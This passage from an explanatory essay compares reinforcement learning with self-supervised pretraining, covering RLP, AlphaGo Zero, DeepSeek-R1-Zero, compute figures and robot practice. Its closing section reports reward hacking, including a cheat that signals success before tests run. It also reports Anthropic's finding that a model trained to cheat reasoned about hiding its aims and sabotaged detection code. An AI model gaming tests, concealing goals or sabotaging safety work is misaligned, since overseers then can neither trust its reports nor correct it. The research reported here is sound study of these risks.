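The paper claims a 17% relative improvement over continued pretraining, or about 5 points. Nearly all of that lead comes from science and general knowledge questions, which count twice in the average because they are scored in two ways. In mathematics, RLP scored 31.7 and continued pretraining 30.8. The continued pretraining model had also got worse on some of the knowledge tests, which made it easier to beat.

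RLP uses more computing than ordinary pretraining on the same tokens, because the model also has to write the thoughts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP kept its advantage when they matched the total computing by giving ordinary pretraining 35 times as much data. This is the fairest comparison for deciding whether reward must come last, and it favours introducing reward before the usual final stage.

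As with several earlier methods, much of RLP's advantage disappeared with further training. RLP raised the average score of a 12-billion-weight Nvidia model from 42.8 to 61.3. After SFT and RL, the same average was about 65.3 without RLP and 68.1 with it. Later training could therefore produce most of the initial gain without RLP.

### Whether this is still self-supervision

RPT and RLP use RL algorithms, since the model tries out thoughts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Trial and error is needed because the text contains the next token but not the thought that would help predict it. But all the information from outside comes from the text. Under the earlier distinction between numbers that measure success at a task and numbers that record something that happened, the target is a record of what somebody wrote, and the reward only measures how well the model predicted it.

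These methods therefore get their information from the data, as self-supervised learning does, but use reinforcement learning to learn from it. They support Silver's view that an agent can learn to predict in order to gain reward, but they don't challenge LeCun's claim about where the information comes from. The reward also doesn't give the model any goal beyond prediction, since a thought that helps it predict a false statement gets the same reward as one that helps it predict a true statement.

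Both methods also start with a model that can already write sensible text. An untrained model's thoughts would be random strings, so one would be unlikely to help more than another. The experiments show that reward can be used before the end of training, but they don't show that training can start with it.

The best balance between prediction and reward also depends on the aim. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training (more next-token prediction) and RL, both on problems of the same difficulty. Including the model's attempts, RL on 102,400 problems with six attempts each used as much compute as next-token training on 2.1 billion tokens. Giving RL 20% of the budget produced the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the range used in training, while giving it 80% was best for problems with 15 to 20. But with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more,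 RL alone produced the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. The model had already been pretrained on 10 billion tokens, so even this result concerns how soon RL can take over from prediction and doesn't show whether RL can replace it from the start.

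## Systems trained at scale, and how much of their training used reward

In board games, reinforcement learning has completely replaced pretraining. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, started with random weights, trained without human games, and became stronger than every earlier Go program. It is the best piece of evidence for Silver's side. But like most accounts of large systems, it is a case report, not a controlled experiment. Such reports show that a method can work, but seldom show which part of it was responsible for the results.

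### Go without human games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop with one network. The network takes a board position and produces two things: a probability $p$ for each possible move, and a value $v$ that estimates whether the player to move will win. Before every move the program runs 1,600 simulations, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, evaluates that position with the network, and updates the average value of the moves that led there. Better moves receive more visits, so the visit counts give a new set of probabilities, $\pi$, which usually favours much stronger moves than $p$ does. The program plays a move drawn from $\pi$ and continues until the game ends with a result $z$, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training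 then minimises

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the value estimate towards the actual result. The second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights $\theta$ small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target.

AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which was first trained on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

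The team also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. The result supports Silver and Sutton's claim that imitating people limits an agent. It is weaker evidence about LeCun's proposal, because the human-trained network learned to copy moves rather than predict their consequences.

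### Where AlphaGo Zero's knowledge came from

Self-play keeps the odds close to even, so the result of each game supplies nearly one bit. The search supplies a far more detailed target. Go has 361 points and a player may also pass, so identifying one move takes up to 8.5 bits. Over a 200-move game that comes to as much as 1,700 bits, not counting the information in $\pi$ about the alternative moves.

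However, the data-processing inequality implies that the search can't add information from outside, since it computes everything from the network and the rules. The designers gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules of Go, which it used to work out the position after each simulated move and to score finished games. Those rules determine the best move in every position, and together with the moves played, they determine the winner of each self-play game. The rules therefore contained all the information about the game, but the program lacked the computing power to work out their consequences. Training stored some of those consequences in the network.

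The 4.9 million one-bit game results don't limit how well AlphaGo Zero could play, because a count of bits limits only what an agent can learn about an unknown environment, and the rules of Go are fully known. The door robot, by contrast, can't compute from first principles how the handle turns or how heavy the door is.

The rules of Go also gave the program a perfect version of the world model that LeCun wants an agent to learn by observation. Planning with this model raised the trained network's Elo rating from 3,055, when it simply played its most probable move, to 5,185, when it searched for five seconds per move. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. MuZero later learned its own model instead of receiving the rules, so this kind of planning doesn't need an exact model. But MuZero could still practise in a simulator for as long as its designers could pay for it.

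### The same loop in chess and shogi

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, tested whether the method depended on features specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its meaning. The new program, AlphaZero, did not use this fact, and its settings were nearly the same for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and drew the other 72. It won 90 of 100 shogi games against the champion program Elmo and lost eight.

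AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, which included 20,000 chip-hours of self-play. The team used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and only 64 newer ones to train the network. They also trained a separate network from random weights for each kind of game, so nothing learned in chess helped with shogi.

Systems trained by self-play learned some of what human players know, but in a different order. AlphaZero found the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself. AlphaGo Zero found many standard corner sequences in Go and later preferred variations that professionals hadn't known. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that beginners learn in their first lessons, only late in training.

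### Outcome reward on a pretrained model

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying an outcome reward to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model already trained on trillions of words. They skipped the usual stage of supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples would restrict how the model reasoned. They gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic. It received one reward for a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required markers. Neither reward depended on how the model reasoned.

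Training took 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. First-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when the model answered each question repeatedly and only its most common answer counted. The average human competitor scored 37.8%. The model's answers also became much longer, and words such as "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start.

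The developers' settings affected how this reasoning developed, although they are right that it developed by itself in the sense that nobody demonstrated it. The word "wait", which they treat as a sign of reflection, was almost absent early in training and became common only after about step 8,000. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum answer length, and they attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to that change.

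Pretraining had also done much to prepare the model for RL. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the base model had seen a large amount of written-out reasoning, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. The developers say this enabled it to propose plausible solutions, and RL could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. Their account agrees with the theorems on coverage and with most of the pass@k experiments.

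Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation for the gains. The team removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with its tests, though it concedes that paraphrased questions could have survived. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff for the pretraining data, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built from the same base.

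Comparing those two models also shows that the reward changed scores on knowledge tests much less than scores on the AIME. R1-Zero scored 88.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the scores were 30.3% and 24.9%, and on the AIME they were 77.9% and 39.2%. One would expect this from a reward that carries few bits of information, all of them about solving problems.

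R1-Zero, however, switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek therefore built its released model, R1, with two stages of supervised fine-tuning and two of RL. These stages raised the score on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with another model's, from 24.7% to 87.6%, but AIME accuracy only from 77.9% to 79.8%.

### What developers have disclosed about computing

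The R1-Zero run used 101,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H800s and cost about $202,000. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 processor-hours for pretraining the base model, so RL used 3.8% as much processor time. Both figures leave out earlier experiments. The report lists only 5,000 processor-hours for turning the base model into the chat model DeepSeek-V3, excluding the training that extended the length of text it could handle.

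Other developers have disclosed less. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 258,048 processor hours for the RL stage of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, or three weeks on 512 H800s. That is two and a half times the R1-Zero run, but the table doesn't list hours for the model's pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's budget for post-training (all training after pretraining) exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost.

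Toby Ord has assembled the best public collection of clues about the American companies. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reports that OpenAI used about ten times as much computing on RL for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Because OpenAI removed the absolute amounts from its charts, Ord's illustration, in which RL grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining, is a guess. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that it had used about as much computing on RL as on pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that point but were probably close.

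| System | RL relative to pretraining | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% | Processor hours for all post-training, including SFT |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 3.8% | Processor hours for one RL run |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | More than 10% | Cost of all post-training |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 100% | Height of the bars on a launch chart |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No pretraining | Self-play and network training |

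The language-model figures suggest a steep rise within a year, but they measure different things. Figures for post-training include supervised stages as well as RL. Figures in processor hours make RL look larger than a count of arithmetic operations would, because generating attempts uses the hardware less efficiently than reading text.

### Why hours and bits come apart

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 44 trillion bits at Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token. The correctness rewards in RL supplied at most 5.3 million bits, and the format reward could add little once the model had learned the format. RL used 3.8% as many computing hours as pretraining but supplied about one eight-millionth as many bits, so pretraining supplied around 300,000 times as many bits per hour.

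If DeepSeek had spent as many hours on RL as on pretraining, with RL yielding the same number of bits per hour as it actually did, RL would have accounted for half the computing but only about one bit in 300,000. A launch chart with equal bars for pretraining and RL computing is therefore consistent with LeCun's claim about quantity, but it doesn't support his claim about importance, since a developer wouldn't pay for that much RL without expecting a large improvement.

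The share of computing used for RL mainly measures how much computing it takes to obtain a signal. Text already exists, so a model only has to process it. An RL agent has to produce every attempt before anyone can score it, and on a hard task it produces many failures for each success. AlphaZero, which used 5,000 chips to play games and 64 to train on them, is the clearest example. Longer tasks require more computing per attempt, but the score carries no more information, so RL's share of computing can rise even as the information obtained per hour falls.

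### The returns from more RL

Ord also tried to estimate how much additional RL improves a model, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times more compute for RL training raised AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%. In the other, 100 times more compute when answering, which lets the model think for longer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. The second chart's slope is about twice as steep. Because both charts show compute on a logarithmic scale, Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times more.

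The figure of 10,000 times is rounded. A gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies about 4,300 times, and a later OpenAI chart, in which o1 and o3 together rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, implies about 7,400. These differences hardly affect the argument, because with any of these numbers, scaling RL would bring much smaller gains than scaling thinking time.

Ord argues that scaling up RL has been worth the compute only because RL started so small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises total training compute by about 9%. Once the two are equal, ten times more RL multiplies the total by 5.5. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected one more tenfold increase in RL that would add little to total compute, and a month later he allowed that this increase could be 10 or 100 times. He also combined several rough conversion rates to estimate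 that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research group that tracks AI progress, advises caution about the 10,000 figure. The slopes come from a few points on charts whose axes lacked numbers, and a trend can depend on details that outsiders don't know. Ord's November version partly answers this with a copy of the chart that shows relative amounts of computing. The objection that better algorithms could steepen the slope is harder to answer. Epoch AI cites a study in which an improved RL method gained accuracy more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though with far less computing than o1 or o3 used. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases needed, which would reduce 10,000 to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while RL was a small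 part of its costs.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the gains from RL come largely through longer outputs. Ord estimates that in one early case RL enabled a model to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. It is hard to divide the credit between RL and the additional thinking, because the thinking produces most of the improvement but the base model couldn't use it productively before RL. Epoch AI also says that more RL has let models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking time. It offers no experiment to support this, and longer outputs are again part of its explanation.

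Neither text establishes how much a model learns from reward. Ord's slopes measure improvement per dollar spent on RL, but the first few bits of a reward signal can change a model a great deal even if returns then diminish steeply. His data also end with GPT-5, from August 2025, so they don't cover later training methods.

### Practice after imitation in robots

A robot can't gather experience as quickly as a program that plays five million games in three days, so it has more to gain from training before it starts to practise. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a model that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. It first learned from demonstrations that people gave by remote control. The robots then practised tasks such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso, and people sometimes took over to correct mistakes.

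The company's method, Recap, uses reward to sort this experience. A value function learns to predict how far the robot is from finishing the task. If an action brings the robot closer than the value function predicted, the method labels the action "good". Otherwise, it labels the action "bad". The policy then trains on all the recordings, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the "good" label. This lets the policy learn from failed attempts without copying them.

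Physical Intelligence reports that on some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. This improvement doesn't measure the effect of reward alone, because the robot also learned from human corrections, which show it what to do and not only how well it did. Recap also depended on imitation to get started, since a robot that had never seen anyone use an espresso machine would have had very few good actions to label.

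### Rewarded cheating and its side effects

A reward can also teach something its designers didn't want. When DeepSeek trained a model with a helpfulness reward assigned by another network, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming. Guo and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward to score well without doing what it was meant to encourage. In R1's final RL stage, they used rewards based on human preferences only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training risked the same problem.

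Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examined what else a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through additional training documents or in its instructions. One way was to end the program with a success signal before the tests ran. They then trained the model with RL on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating.

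The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half its answers included reasoning about hiding its real aims by pretending to behave well. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The reward was based only on whether programs passed the tests, and never favoured deception about goals or sabotage of research.

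In some runs, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The effect of rewarding similar cheating therefore depended heavily on how the instructions described it. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human text that people who cheat against instructions tend to be dishonest in other ways, so training that reinforced the cheating also reinforced other dishonest behaviour. If so, the reward supplied a few bits of information about which programs passed, and pretraining determined how widely those bits changed the model.

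After ordinary safety training, which rewarded good answers in conversation, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools.

The researchers deliberately made cheating likely by supplying the tricks and choosing tasks where those tricks worked, so the numbers don't estimate how often ordinary training produces such a model. Some of the tests were also artificial, and the misbehaviour was easy to detect.
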